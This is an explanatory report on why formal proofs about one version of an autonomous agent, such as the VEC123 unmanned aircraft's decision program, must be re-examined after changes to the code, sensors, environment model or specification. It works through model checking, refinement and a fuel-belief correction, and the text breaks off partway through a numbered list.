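# Re-verification and re-validation of a revised agent: why a formal proof about one version cannot be assumed to hold for the next

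## Verification, validation and the kind of agent they are applied to

Re-verification and re-validation are checks that engineers repeat on a system after someone changes it. Any engineered product can need them. They are harder to plan for autonomous agents (programs that choose actions in an environment to reach goals people have given them) because part of the evidence may be a mathematical proof, which concerns one exact version of the program.

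Before a new type of unmanned aircraft may fly in civil airspace, its manufacturer has to give a regulator, such as the Civil Aviation Authority in Britain, evidence that the aircraft meets the regulations. The maker of an ordinary aircraft can assume a qualified crew, but if a program makes the pilot's decisions, the regulator must assess that program too. Suppose the manufacturer has proved that the program obeys the rules of the air, which are roughly a highway code for aircraft, and a designer then edits a few lines to fix an unrelated fault. Nobody has shown either that the edited program is unsafe or that it obeys the rules, so someone has to determine what the old proof still establishes and which work the manufacturer must repeat.

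Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe a small example of this situation in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Their aircraft, VEC123, existed only as software. They wrote 23 formal rules for its decision-making program, some from the published rules of the air and some from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does. They examined the program with a proof tool and a flight simulator, and corrected and rechecked it as they worked.

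### Two checks with similar names

Verification checks that a system meets its stated specification, while validation checks that it does what people need in the conditions in which they will use it. IEEE (2024), the engineers' professional association, makes much the same distinction in its current standard, 1012-2024, between whether development products conform to their requirements and whether the finished product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The standard covers new systems, systems that engineers are maintaining or reusing, and the interfaces between parts.

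Formal verification uses proof or exhaustive search rather than testing examples. After a change, re-verification repeats the check against the specification, and re-validation repeats the check of performance in realistic conditions. A new sensor, a retuned autopilot or busier airspace also produces a revised system, even if the agent's decision program is unchanged.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. Under the British rules of the air, when two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, "each shall alter its course to the right". An agent that always turns right in this situation meets the specification, but Webster, Fisher and colleagues describe a case in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* where it can still do the wrong thing. The oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that its pilot is about to turn left. That pilot's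 left is the agent's right, so a right turn now takes both aircraft to the same side and makes a collision more likely.

They then wrote a version that takes the other aircraft's apparent intention into account and turns left when the other aircraft does. Unlike the earlier version, this one does what a good pilot would do but breaks the rule as they had first formalised it. They kept the program and rewrote the rule, with separate cases for an intruder that means to go right, one that means to go left and one whose intention is unknown, and the new agent satisfied all of them. Improving the agent had therefore required changing the specification, and the earlier result, though still correct for the earlier agent, no longer established what anyone wanted to know.

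### Beliefs, goals and plans

The decision program in these studies is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are the statements it currently holds about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or false. Its desires, which programmers usually call goals, are what it is meant to bring about, and its intentions are the steps it has committed to. Webster and colleagues say they do not credit the program with beliefs in the human sense. They use the vocabulary because people find it natural for describing behaviour, and because it leaves the reasons for a decision in the program, where an engineer can read them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) emphasise this last advantage in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. A neural network can also act on its own, but the reasons for what it does are often opaque.

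What the agent does from moment to moment depends on its plans. Each has the form

event : guard <- deeds

The event is whatever sets the plan off, such as a message from a sensor. The guard is a condition, normally about the agent's beliefs and goals. If the event occurs and the guard is true, the agent carries out the deeds, which may be actions, messages, or additions to and deletions from its own beliefs. Here is one plan for the aircraft, put into ordinary words:

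*an alert reports an intruder ahead* : *the agent believes that the flight phase is X* <- *set the phase to "emergency avoid"; remember X; inform the autopilot*

Remembering X lets a companion plan return the aircraft to its former phase, for instance "cruise", once the alert ends. The plan comes from *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, whose agent had 23 plans. The agent in the *Formal Methods* paper had 44. Both agents are called the Executive, so even within one research group, "the Executive satisfies the rule" is incomplete unless the reader knows which agent is meant.

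In *Certification of a Civil UAS*, Cameron, Webster and colleagues (2011) describe how the Executive accepts or rejects routes but does not physically fly the aircraft. A Planner beneath it holds a map and computes the routes with a shortest-path algorithm. The Executive might reject the quicker of two routes because that route passes too close to another aircraft. The flight control system then works out the headings for the approved route and moves the ailerons, elevator and throttle to hold them.

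Information loses detail as it passes up to the Executive. A sensor may register another aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8 degrees, at 161.3 knots, and all of that can reach the Executive as a single belief that the separation is safe. This loss of detail helps verification. Fisher, Dennis and Webster observe that an agent rarely bases a choice on a sensor's exact value, and more often on whether the value has crossed a threshold, so its decisions involve a limited number of distinct situations, while the aircraft's motion passes through a huge and possibly infinite range. They therefore propose formal verification for the decisions, mathematical analysis and simulated trials for the continuous control, and trials in real surroundings for the hardware.

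### Model checking, and one rule as a formula

The formal technique in the aircraft studies is model checking. A model checker explores every reachable state of a program, or of a model of one, to check for violations of a property, which is a rule written as a logical formula. Wherever two or more things could happen next, it follows each of them. If it finds a violation, it stops and prints the states that led there. If it runs out of states without finding one, the property holds for every trace, or complete sequence of states that the system can pass through. An ordinary test run tries only one trace. The drawback of exhaustive search is that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of branches.

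Most of the branching comes from outside the agent, because the program does not determine its sensor readings. The model checker therefore needs an environment model, a simplified description of the agent's surroundings that supplies the possible inputs. For the *Formal Methods* paper, Webster and colleagues wrote a sensor unit that raises and withdraws collision alerts at arbitrary times, and the checker explored the resulting alternatives.

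They did this in two ways. They described the aircraft's decision-making in a modelling language and checked the description, which took milliseconds. They also checked a working agent program, which took minutes or hours for a single rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) point out in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that the slower method has the advantage of removing a layer of abstraction, so the result concerns the actual implementation. With a separate model, somebody also has to show that the program matches the model, and show it again whenever either changes.

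The formulas use linear temporal logic, an extension of ordinary logic for statements about time. Two of its operators are enough for the rule about head-on encounters, together with one for belief:

- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment.
- B(exec, p): the Executive believes p.

The sign ⇒ means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Webster and colleagues turn the head-on rule into this:

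□( B(exec, intruderAircraft) ⇒ ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)) )

In words, whenever the Executive believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has put the aircraft into the emergency-avoid phase.

The formula omits the right turn required by the English sentence. The Planner is responsible for computing a route that bears right around the intruder, and the proof assumes that it does so. The formula also sets no deadline. "Eventually" puts no limit on the delay, so a trace in which the Executive reacts ten minutes late satisfies the formula as well as one in which it reacts at once. Some model checkers can handle real-time limits such as "within five seconds", and Webster and colleagues mention them as a possible extension. The same formula is also used for two other rules, one on the commander's general responsibility to avoid collisions and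 one on flying dangerously close to other aircraft.

The version in the *Formal Methods* paper was different:

□( B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ⇒ B(exec, direction(right)) )

This formula keeps the right turn and allows no delay between the two beliefs. Both formulas are translations of the same sentence in the regulations, but an agent could satisfy either without satisfying the other. Anyone who inherits a proof that "the agent obeys the head-on rule" therefore needs the exact formula that was proved, since a later check against a different formula would not repeat the earlier check.

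The belief operator limits what the proof covers. If the sensor misses an intruder, the Executive never acquires the belief on the left of the arrow, so the formula remains true even though the aircraft may fly into the intruder. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. They propose to prove □B(agent, ¬bad), that the agent always believes the bad thing to be absent, rather than □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. They argue that a model of the whole system and the real world would rest on assumptions buried so deep that its users might never see them. A proof about beliefs is narrower and easier to interpret. It shows that the agent, given the information it has, does not knowingly choose the dangerous option. Other evidence is needed to establish what happens in the air as a result.

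### What a simulation adds to an environment model

Some of that other evidence comes from high-fidelity simulation, in which the whole system runs in a detailed model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The environment model in the *Formal Methods* study was much simpler and contained little besides messages. Intruders had no positions and appeared only as alerts that came and went. The navigation component did not navigate, because the model had no locations, and there was no aircraft body or flight control system. This was adequate for checking the Executive's decisions, because the Executive would have received only the messages.

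The simulator that Cameron and colleagues built combines a model of a light aircraft's flight dynamics with autopilot functions for heading, speed and altitude, real terrain data for the United Kingdom, and air traffic that follows flight plans taken from recorded movements. The Executive plugs into this simulator and flies from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland. These flights reveal facts that no set of messages could contain. For example, the Executive may believe that it is turning right, but that belief does not include the rate of turn. When the researchers commanded a turn of 90 degrees in the simulator, the aircraft did not quite reach the intended rate of three degrees a second, and they concluded that the controller needed more tuning.

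Each simulator run still covers only one trace. Engineers can vary the inputs and run a scenario repeatedly, but Cameron and colleagues say that potentially billions of scenarios might need investigation, and concede that this testing could still miss a critical failure. A high-fidelity simulation can also leave out real conditions. In their first experiments, the collision-avoidance function received the exact position and heading of every other aircraft, whereas real sensors give intermittent readings with errors.

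Environment models vary in detail, and some rules can be checked only in a detailed one. For example, a minimum separation of 500 feet cannot be checked in a model without distances. However, Webster and colleagues explain that a more realistic model may not give a more reliable proof. If an alert is simply on or off, the checker can try both values and so reach every decision that depends on it. When aircraft with positions and speeds replace the alert, the model may contain no intruder that ever approaches head-on, and the checker then never reaches the part of the program that deals with one. Their remedy is to use several environment models at different levels of detail.

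The aircraft papers use "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. To find out whether a detailed environment model was accurate, the researchers compared its output with the flight simulator's. Webster and colleagues call this verifying the environment model in *Towards Certification*. The later *Generating Certification Evidence* uses "verifying" in the relevant heading but "validate" in the conclusion for the same comparison. Under the IEEE distinction it is validation, because it tests whether the model is good enough for its intended use, which is to represent the aircraft's surroundings in a proof. The validation is indirect, however, since the simulator is also a model, and agreement between the two does not show how closely either would match a real aircraft.

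## What a formal proof covers and which changes remove it

A successful model check concerns one program, one environment model and one formula. If A is the agent, E the environment model and P the property, computer scientists write the result as

A ∥ E ⊨ P

The formula means that agent A in environment model E satisfies property P. The two bars mean that the agent and the environment model run together, each receiving the other's outputs, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

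No aircraft appears in this statement. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from the model to the real machine as an implication, which in the present notation is roughly:

(A ∥ E ⊨ P) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the corresponding property in its real surroundings)

If an assumption fails, the result about the model is still true, but nothing follows from it about the machine. For the aircraft described earlier, the main assumptions are these:

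- If another aircraft is on a collision course, the sensors report it and the Executive comes to believe it.
- The Planner's route really does avoid the other aircraft, and bears right where the rule requires a right turn.
- The flight control system flies the route that the Executive has approved.
- The formula captures what the written rule means.

Engineers do not always write such assumptions down. Li and colleagues collected 423 of them from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and gave each one or more labels by topic. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the model itself and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. They infer that many analyses rely on accurate sensing without stating it, though they note that some papers include conditions on perception within a larger model, where their count would miss them. In either case, an engineer who replaces a sensor may find no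 mention of it in the old proof.

Dennis and colleagues make the assumptions explicit in their example of a robot that searches a small grid for a person buried in rubble. They used a model checker to prove, about the robot's reasoning, that if it never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. They then wrote three assumptions as formulas: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square, it believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there, and the person stays still. From the proof and these assumptions, they derived that the robot will eventually find the person. The derivation fails without the third assumption, because a moving person might never share a square with the robot.

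If someone fits a new camera to this robot, they need fresh evidence for the assumption about seeing people. The model-checking result and the derivation can stay as they are, provided that the camera sends the same kinds of message as before.

### Changing one part at a time

When an agent's code changes, a proof about the old version does not by itself establish anything about the new one. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, says that developers must prove an agent's behaviour separately every time they modify its code, and counts this among the main burdens of formal proof. Some edits are exceptions, but someone has to show that for each edit.

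A change in a system's environment can put it outside the proof even if the program stays the same. Dennis and colleagues also checked a program that flies a satellite into formation. In their first checks, the environment model never reported a broken thruster, a restriction they listed in a table of inputs. Under that restriction, and assuming that planning and manoeuvring succeed, they proved that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. When they allowed any of the three thrusters to fail, they proved a weaker property, that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. The second proof took 16,609 states and well over an hour, compared with 33 states and ten seconds for the first. An operator who moved the same program to a satellite with less reliable thrusters could still rely on the weaker result but not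 on the stronger one.

If the property changes, the old proof still holds, but only for the old property. Whether a formula captures a written rule is a matter of judgement that no model checker can settle. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. The aircraft researchers did formalise individual rules by hand, so the remark probably applies best to whole standards. When a regulator rewrites a rule, someone has to translate it again and then check the agent against the new formula. They can skip the check if the new formula follows logically from the old one. For example, a proof that the agent avoids an intruder at once also proves that it avoids the intruder eventually, but the reverse does not hold.

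The easiest changes to overlook are those that leave the agent, the environment model and the formula the same. Suppose engineers retune the flight control system so that the aircraft turns more gently. The Executive still enters the emergency-avoid phase on every alert and the Planner still returns a route to the right, but the aircraft now swings too wide and passes too close to the intruder. Re-running the model checker would give the same result, because none of its inputs has changed. The engineers have lost their evidence that the flight control system flies the approved route, and they have to renew it by analysing the controller and flying the aircraft in simulation.

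A new sensor can cause trouble in two ways. It may be less accurate, so that the formal result still holds but the assumption of truthful sensing does not. It may also send different messages, or the same messages in a new order. Suppose the old sensor kept an alert on until the intruder had passed, as the environment model assumed, but the new one briefly drops the alert whenever it loses the signal. The real inputs now include sequences that the formal check did not cover, so the engineers have to revise the environment model and repeat the check.

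When a neural network interprets the sensor's data, it may be impossible to prove that the assumption about sensing holds. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats a formal check of the network together with its sensor as infeasible, because the network is too complex and the sensor and the random conditions around it are hard to model. Its method instead uses the safety property and the rest of the system to compute an assumption that the network's outputs must meet for the property to hold. Developers can then check the network against this assumption during testing and operation. If they retrain the network, the assumption stays the same and they only need new evidence that the network meets it, but if they revise the decision program, they have to compute the assumption again.

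### A worked example with low fuel

A change to the agent's code can also break a rule that seems to have nothing to do with it. Consider a much simplified Executive with two plans, in the notation introduced earlier:

*a collision alert is on* : *the phase is "cruise"* <- *set the phase to "avoid"*

*no collision alert is on* : *the phase is "avoid"* <- *set the phase to "cruise"*

The rule is that an alert is always eventually followed by avoidance:

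□( B(exec, alert) ⇒ ◇B(exec, flightPhase(avoid)) )

In the environment model, a collision alert is either on or off at each step, and it can change at any time. There are only four states, one for each combination of alert and phase, so a reader can check the rule by hand. The alert is on in two of them. If the phase is "cruise", the first plan changes it to "avoid" at the next step, and if the phase is already "avoid", no change is needed, so the rule holds in both states.

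A designer then notices that the aircraft has no response to running out of fuel, and produces version 2 by adding a third plan:

*fuel is low* : *the phase is "cruise"* <- *set the phase to "land"*

The new plan takes priority over the other two. Once the aircraft is landing, it continues to land and no plan responds to an alert. The two old plans are unchanged.

Here is a trace that breaks the rule:

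1. The aircraft is in "cruise" with no signals.
2. A collision alert and a low-fuel warning arrive together. The phase is still "cruise", so both the avoidance plan and the landing plan could run. The landing plan has priority and runs.
3. The phase is now "land". The alert is still on, but the avoidance plan's guard requires the phase to be "cruise", so it cannot run.
4. The phase stays "land" for the rest of the trace, and avoidance never comes.

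The rule also fails if the fuel warning comes first and the alert arrives during the descent.

The avoidance plan worked only because nothing else in the program could take the aircraft out of "cruise" while an alert was waiting. This condition depended on the whole program and appeared nowhere in the plan, so a reviewer who compared the two programs and saw that the plan was unchanged might wrongly conclude that avoidance still worked.

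The engineers would naturally run the model checker again. If they use the old environment model, it reports success. That model was written for version 1, which did not use fuel warnings, so the model never sends one. The landing plan therefore never runs during the check, and version 2 behaves exactly like version 1. The four possible checks give the following results.

| Agent | Signals in the environment model | Reachable states | Does the rule hold? |
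|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | collision alert | 4 | yes |
| Version 2 | collision alert | 4 | yes |
| Version 1 | collision alert, low fuel | 8 | yes |
| Version 2 | collision alert, low fuel | 12 | no |

All four answers are correct, but the second row's answer concerns a world where fuel never runs low, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an aircraft that burns fuel. The number of states in the table did not grow after someone added a plan, which is a warning sign. A more reliable test is to ask the checker to prove that the agent never enters the "land" phase. This proof succeeds with the old environment model, so the engineers know that the check never exercised the plan they had just written.

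Dennis and colleagues list every perception that could reach the agent and have the environment model supply these in all combinations. If the engineers made that list again for version 2, it would include low fuel, and they would avoid this mistake.

The repair is also easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer adds "no collision alert is on" to the guard of the landing plan. This handles signals that arrive together, but the agent still doesn't respond to an alert during the descent, so the rule still fails and the agent needs a further plan for that phase. Or the engineers might decide that an aircraft with almost no fuel should keep descending whatever happens. In that case the error is in the rule rather than the program, as it was with the head-on rule and the pilot who turned left.

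Louise Dennis describes faults of the same kind in a later paper with the same title as the 2013 article, *Verifying autonomous systems*. Her smallest example is a vehicle with two plans, one to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and one to follow a path if it believes there is a path. If the programmer gives the wrong plan priority, the vehicle still behaves correctly in three of the four combinations of obstacle and path, but when both are present it follows the path towards the obstacle. She says that errors like this, where the programmer has not properly specified what to do when several things happen at once, are typical of those the method finds.

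She also reports a real case of a changed cruise control program that passes in a narrow environment model and fails in a wider one. In the wide model, any combination of the program's four inputs could occur at any time. In the narrow one, the driver accelerated only when it was safe and never pressed both pedals together. The check took 8 minutes and 22 seconds with the narrow model, compared with 32 minutes and 17 seconds with the wide one. The original program overrode a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. When the researchers removed this override, the program violated its property in the wide model but still satisfied it in the narrow one, because the driver in that model never tried to accelerate when it was unsafe.

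This restriction was deliberate and the missing fuel warning was an oversight, but the effect on the check is the same. Because the researchers had stated their assumption precisely, they could also build a runtime monitor from it, a program that watches the real inputs and warns when they depart from the assumption. They ran the altered cruise control in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will, and the monitor detected the violation. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) also proposes combining a proof before use with a monitor during use. A monitor is valuable for assumptions that nobody can prove, but it raises the alarm only once the system is outside the conditions of its proof. Someone still has to decide what happens next, and Dennis mentions handing control to a human or entering a fail-safe mode.

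### When the old result carries over

There is one large class of changes after which the old result remains good. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, define a linear-time property as a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies the property if all of its traces are in the set. Write Traces(old) and Traces(new) for everything that the two versions can do. If

Traces(new) ⊆ Traces(old) and Traces(old) ⊆ P

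then

Traces(new) ⊆ P

A change is a refinement if the new system can do only things that the old one could already do. If the old system could do nothing forbidden, then neither can the new one. A refinement therefore preserves every linear-time property that the old version had, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

Baier and Katoen illustrate this with two processes that share a resource and must never use it at the same time. In the original design, if both are waiting, either may go first. Baier and Katoen then remove the step that lets the second process go first, so the first always does. The new system can do only some of what the old one could, so it still never lets both processes use the resource at once, and nobody has to check this again. Similarly, an aircraft designer would not have to check again that routes are safe if the old Planner could return any of several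 safe routes and the new one always returned the shortest of them.

Conversely, if the new version has even one trace that the old version lacked, at least one linear-time property that held before now fails. That property may be one nobody cares about, such as "behaves only in ways that the old version could", but there is no general guarantee that properties survive added behaviour. Version 2 of the Executive has new traces when the environment model allows fuel to run low, so the theorem does not apply then. Under the old environment model, its traces are exactly those of version 1, so the theorem applies and the rule carries over, as the checker found.

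Deleting a step from the diagram of everything the system can do, as Baier and Katoen did, gives a refinement, but deleting a plan from the program may not. If the designer takes the landing plan out of version 2, the aircraft responds to simultaneous signals by avoiding, which version 2 never did. A stricter guard can have the same effect, because when one plan can no longer run, another may run in its place. So even when an edit appears only to restrict the agent, someone has to show that the new traces are a subset of the old ones. The report discusses tools that help with this later.

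Baier and Katoen attach two conditions to the theorem, and both matter in practice.

One condition of the theorem is that neither system has a terminal state, meaning a state with no way out. For example, suppose two sets of traffic lights at a crossing can each change only in step with the other. If both start on red, each waits for the other and neither ever changes. The theorem compares only endless traces, so it leaves out any run that halts. Suppose a new version of the Executive halts as soon as an alert arrives. Its only endless traces are those in which no alert ever comes. All of these were traces of version 1, and all satisfy the avoidance rule because there is no alert to respond to. The new version therefore formally counts as a refinement, even though the agent freezes when the pilot's judgement matters most. The remedy is to search for terminal states first, or to add a step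 from each one back to itself. With the added step, the halted run becomes an endless trace in which the alert is on and avoidance never comes, and the comparison shows that this trace is new.

The other condition is that both systems use the same basic statements, such as "an intruder is ahead". The mathematics can compare only their names. If engineers change the threshold for "an intruder is ahead" from two miles to one, the two sets of traces may match perfectly even though the real aircraft reacts much later than before. A tool that checks only the traces cannot detect this, so the engineers have to record what each statement stands for and check that its meaning has not changed.

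Refinement does not preserve usefulness either. Baier and Katoen point out that an algorithm that never gives any process access to a shared resource satisfies the rule against simultaneous use. Similarly, an aircraft that never takes off never breaks a rule about collisions. Some requirements are also about what a system could do. "It is always possible to divert to another airport" is not a linear-time property, because no single trace can show which other options were open at each point. A refinement may remove the option to divert and still preserve every linear-time property.

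### What no general checker can do

Jilk argues that no tool can decide, for every agent and every set of rules, whether the agent always obeys the rules. Such a tool would be ideal if every change to an agent may need a new check.

He describes an agent as alternating between acting and perceiving. The record of its actions and perceptions so far is a history, and a set of rules, which he calls a deontology, divides all possible histories into good and bad ones. He requires that at least one history be bad and that the agent always have some way to keep a good history good, so that the problem is not trivial. An agent passes if, starting from any good history, it always chooses an action that keeps the history good.

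At least one way of choosing actions passes, because a good continuation always exists. At least one other fails, because one can take any bad history, trace it back to a point where it was still good, and construct an agent that takes the wrong step there. Passing is therefore a property that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general procedure for deciding such a property when it concerns what a program computes rather than how it is written. So no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it passes.

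One step in Jilk's argument depends on an unstated assumption that at least one program can follow the rules. His conditions ensure that a good action always exists, but not that any program can work out which action it is. If no program could, every agent would fail, and deciding whether a given agent follows the rules would be trivial. The assumption is safe for any rules that an engineer might reasonably impose on an aircraft.

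A more concrete construction leads to the same conclusion. For any computer program M, we can build an agent that runs one instruction of M at its first step, two at its second, and so on. The agent stays out of closed airspace as long as M has not finished and enters it if M ever finishes, so it obeys the rule "never enter closed airspace" if and only if M runs forever. A tool that could tell, for every agent, whether it obeys this rule could therefore also tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

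Rice's theorem also rules out a tool that could take any two versions of any program and decide whether they behave alike. Such a tool would be a very useful shortcut after a change.

These results concern tools that work for all agents. Jilk himself says that they do not prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent obeys the rules, and gives the easy example of an agent that never acts. They also do not apply to finite-state agents, because the construction above needs an agent that can carry on an arbitrarily long computation, whereas an agent with a fixed number of states must eventually return to one it has already been in. A model checker's exhaustive search of finitely many states must end, which is why Baier and Katoen's procedure for checking rules about individual states requires a finite system. Dennis and colleagues likewise assume that any run of their agents passes through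 finitely many different states.

For finite-state agents, the practical limit is size. Dennis and colleagues hit this limit when they tried to prove that their satellite would recover from a broken thruster and reach its position. With one thruster that could break, the check took about seven minutes. With three, the structure the checker needed was too large to build in a reasonable time, so they published the result for one thruster and stated the restriction.

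Jilk accepts that agents of this kind probably escape his theorem, but he thinks they give up too much to do so. Their designers make verification tractable by restricting the agent to abstract symbols and leaving perception and physical action to other components. In his view, the resulting proof covers the agent's intentions but leaves out the hard part of the problem. Dennis and colleagues chose this limit deliberately, so the disagreement is over how much such a guarantee is worth. Jilk is writing about general artificial intelligence, which would have to cope with any environment, and he allows that a limited, abstract approach can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain. Civil airspace is much closer to such a domain, so his objection is weaker for the unmanned aircraft. It is still a good reason to put as much effort into the assumptions about sensors, planner and flight controls as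 into the proof itself.

To reduce the work of proving every revision afresh, he also suggests placing a separate filter between the agent and its actuators. The filter would compare each proposed action with the rules and replace any action that broke them. Developers would have to prove the filter correct once, and could then revise the agent, or let it learn, without repeating that proof. This works only if the agent cannot tamper with the filter and a program can decide whether an action conforms to the rules. The filter also depends on what the inputs and outputs mean, so with a new sensor or actuator, developers would have to update the rules and check the filter again.

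## An unmanned aircraft checked, corrected and checked again

Researchers at the University of Liverpool and its Virtual Engineering Centre worked on the simulated aircraft VEC123 from 2011 to 2014. They published enough of their programs and results for a reader to follow two corrections from beginning to end. One correction changed the agent, and the other changed only the environment model. The researchers ran the model checker again after each correction, but both times they left open a question that matters to anyone planning a repeat check.

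### The Executive and its subsystems

The Executive takes a flight through eleven phases, from waiting on the parking ramp to taxiing in at the destination. Its programmers wrote it in Gwendolen, a language for belief-desire-intention agents whose programs a model checker can run directly. It exchanges messages with seven subsystems: air traffic control, a detect-and-avoid sensor, a service that reports weather and closed airspace, the fuel system, navigation, the Planner, and a vehicle subsystem that reports engine health and tracks the flight phase.

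The Executive polls these subsystems in turn. Webster and colleagues chose polling so that the subsystems could not overwhelm the Executive with messages. It also gives the model checker fewer states to explore. A later designer who let the sensors interrupt the Executive at any moment would therefore need a new proof, which would probably take longer than the old one.

The subsystems are easy to exchange. Webster and colleagues mention removing the air traffic control link to see how the aircraft behaves without it, and adding a particle detector for flights in radioactive areas. Either change would produce a revised system, even if the Executive's existing plans stayed the same.

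### The 23 properties

Seven of the properties come from the published rules of the air, and fourteen come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good judgement expected of a competent pilot. The researchers added the last two while making the two corrections. One is a version of the 500-foot rule with real distances, and the other is a rule about deleting old fuel readings.

Some of the properties are simple conditions. For example, the aircraft may not taxi without permission:

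□( B(exec, taxying) ⇒ B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven) )

Two similar formulas cover lining up on the runway and taking off. Others require the Executive to keep doing something. A pilot must pay attention to fuel throughout the flight, which becomes

□◇B(exec, polled(fuel))

The two operators together mean "again and again, without end". The Executive regularly deletes its record of polling the fuel system, so it can satisfy this formula only by polling again.

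A few requirements would be too obvious to state for a human pilot. One is that the Executive must stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete. Another is that it must keep trying until then. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this second requirement is strict, because the Executive is not allowed to give up even when it decides that the mission is impossible.

Translating a rule into logic can also make it stricter than intended. Under the rules of the air, an aircraft that cannot contact certain destinations by radio must not set off if the forecast there is bad enough. The corresponding formula requires the Executive to stay on the ramp permanently if it ever believes, while on the ramp, that these conditions hold. If the Executive were later revised to wait for better weather and then depart, it would obey the regulation but violate the formula, so the failed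 check would not be evidence of a fault in the new plan.

The checks also assume that the sensors are always accurate. Webster, Fisher and colleagues examined the effect of dropping this assumption in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They applied a probabilistic model checker, which computes how likely a property is to hold, to a simpler model of the aircraft. With a sensor that recognised 95% of the intruders approaching head-on, the aircraft took avoiding action as required on only 87% of the model's possible paths. This figure is probably lower than 95% because one path can contain several encounters, and a single miss breaks the rule. A manufacturer who changed the sensor could repeat the calculation with the new sensor's accuracy.

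### The simulator

The flight simulator joins three existing programs through a central software hub. FLIGHTLAB, a commercial package, provides the flight dynamics; X-Plane, a consumer flight simulator, provides the terrain; and a modified version of London Control, an air traffic control game, provides the other traffic.

Cameron and colleagues used the simulator to stage a head-on encounter. VEC123 flies towards a waypoint on a heading of about 7 degrees, and an intruder approaches at the same altitude on a heading of 187 degrees. When the two are 20,000 feet apart, the flight control system notifies the Executive, which decides that the aircraft must avoid the intruder and changes the flight phase. The aircraft turns right, passes the intruder and returns to its route. Cameron and colleagues present the simulator as a way to collect evidence early in a design, but they give no procedure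 for repeating the tests after a redesign. The group's later papers contain actual cases of such repeated testing.

### A fuel reading that was never deleted

Webster and colleagues first flew VEC123 through an encounter of this kind in the simulator and then checked the Executive against their properties. Most of the properties held, but some did not. They describe one failure in detail. The requirement was that whenever the Executive has a belief about its fuel level, it should eventually delete that belief:

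□( B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)) ⇒ ◇¬B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)) )

Here L is the fuel level and N is the number of the message that reported it. The rule matters because the fuel level falls during flight. If the Executive keeps an old reading after receiving a new one, it has two beliefs about its fuel, and at most one is correct. It might then use the higher figure and approve a route that the aircraft does not have the fuel to fly.

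The model checker stopped with an error after 5 minutes and 41 seconds, having explored 28 new states. The researchers ran it again in a slower mode that prints all of the agent's beliefs at every step. In the state that caused the error, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh, taxied in and parked, and the Executive still believed that it had 200 litres of fuel.

Since the error appeared at the end of the flight, they looked first at the plans for approach and landing, but those plans did delete the fuel belief. They then read through the rest of the program and found three points at which the Executive received a fuel level:

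1. before it taxied out at the start of the mission
2. before its approach to the destination
3. before it taxied in after landing

The agent deleted a fuel belief at only two points. The checker had reported the error at the end of the flight, but the cause was a missing deletion at the start of the mission.

The belief that survived came from the second fuel message, which is slightly puzzling because the missing deletion belonged to the first. A possible explanation is that each deletion removes only one fuel belief. If the Executive held two, a later plan could have removed the older reading and left the newer one.

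To correct the fault, the researchers added one instruction, −fuel(level,F,N), to the plan that runs once the taxi route is in effect. They checked the same property again, and it held. The failed run had ended on the afternoon of 12 September 2012, and the successful one ended the following afternoon.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Result | property violated | no errors |
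| Running time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states explored | 28 | 365 |

The second run took about 21 times as long because it had to explore everything, while the first stopped at the violation. The difference is not evidence that the extra instruction made the program more complicated. Anyone scheduling a repeat check should allow for the time a successful run takes, since an estimate based on an earlier failed run may be far too low.

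The simulated flights had not revealed the fault because the researchers always gave VEC123 enough fuel for the scenario, so a wrong belief about its fuel made no difference to what the aircraft did. Webster and colleagues suggest that a simulation might have exposed the fault if the aircraft had arrived near Sumburgh with too little fuel to approach and land.

### What else the correction could have changed

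The only repeat check that Webster and colleagues describe after this correction is of the property that had failed. They list the other properties as successfully checked, but they do not say which version of the Executive each result belongs to. An instruction that deletes a belief can affect any rule that needs the belief to be there, and three of the airmanship rules need a fuel belief. Number 17 requires one when the Executive orders the taxi route, number 18 when it orders the cruise route, and number 19 when it orders the approach route. Number 18 is

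□( A(exec, send(planner, enactRoute, cruise, Num)) ⇒ B(exec, fuel(cruise, level, M)) )

where A(exec, x) means that the Executive does x. Webster and colleagues do not discuss whether the correction affects these three rules. What follows is an inference from the plans they published.

The corrected plan can run only after the Executive has told the Planner to put the taxi route into effect. It then does two things that matter here. It asks the Planner for a route to the destination, passing on the current fuel level, and it deletes the fuel belief. The start of the mission therefore goes like this:

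1. The fuel system reports the fuel level, and the Executive adds a belief about it.
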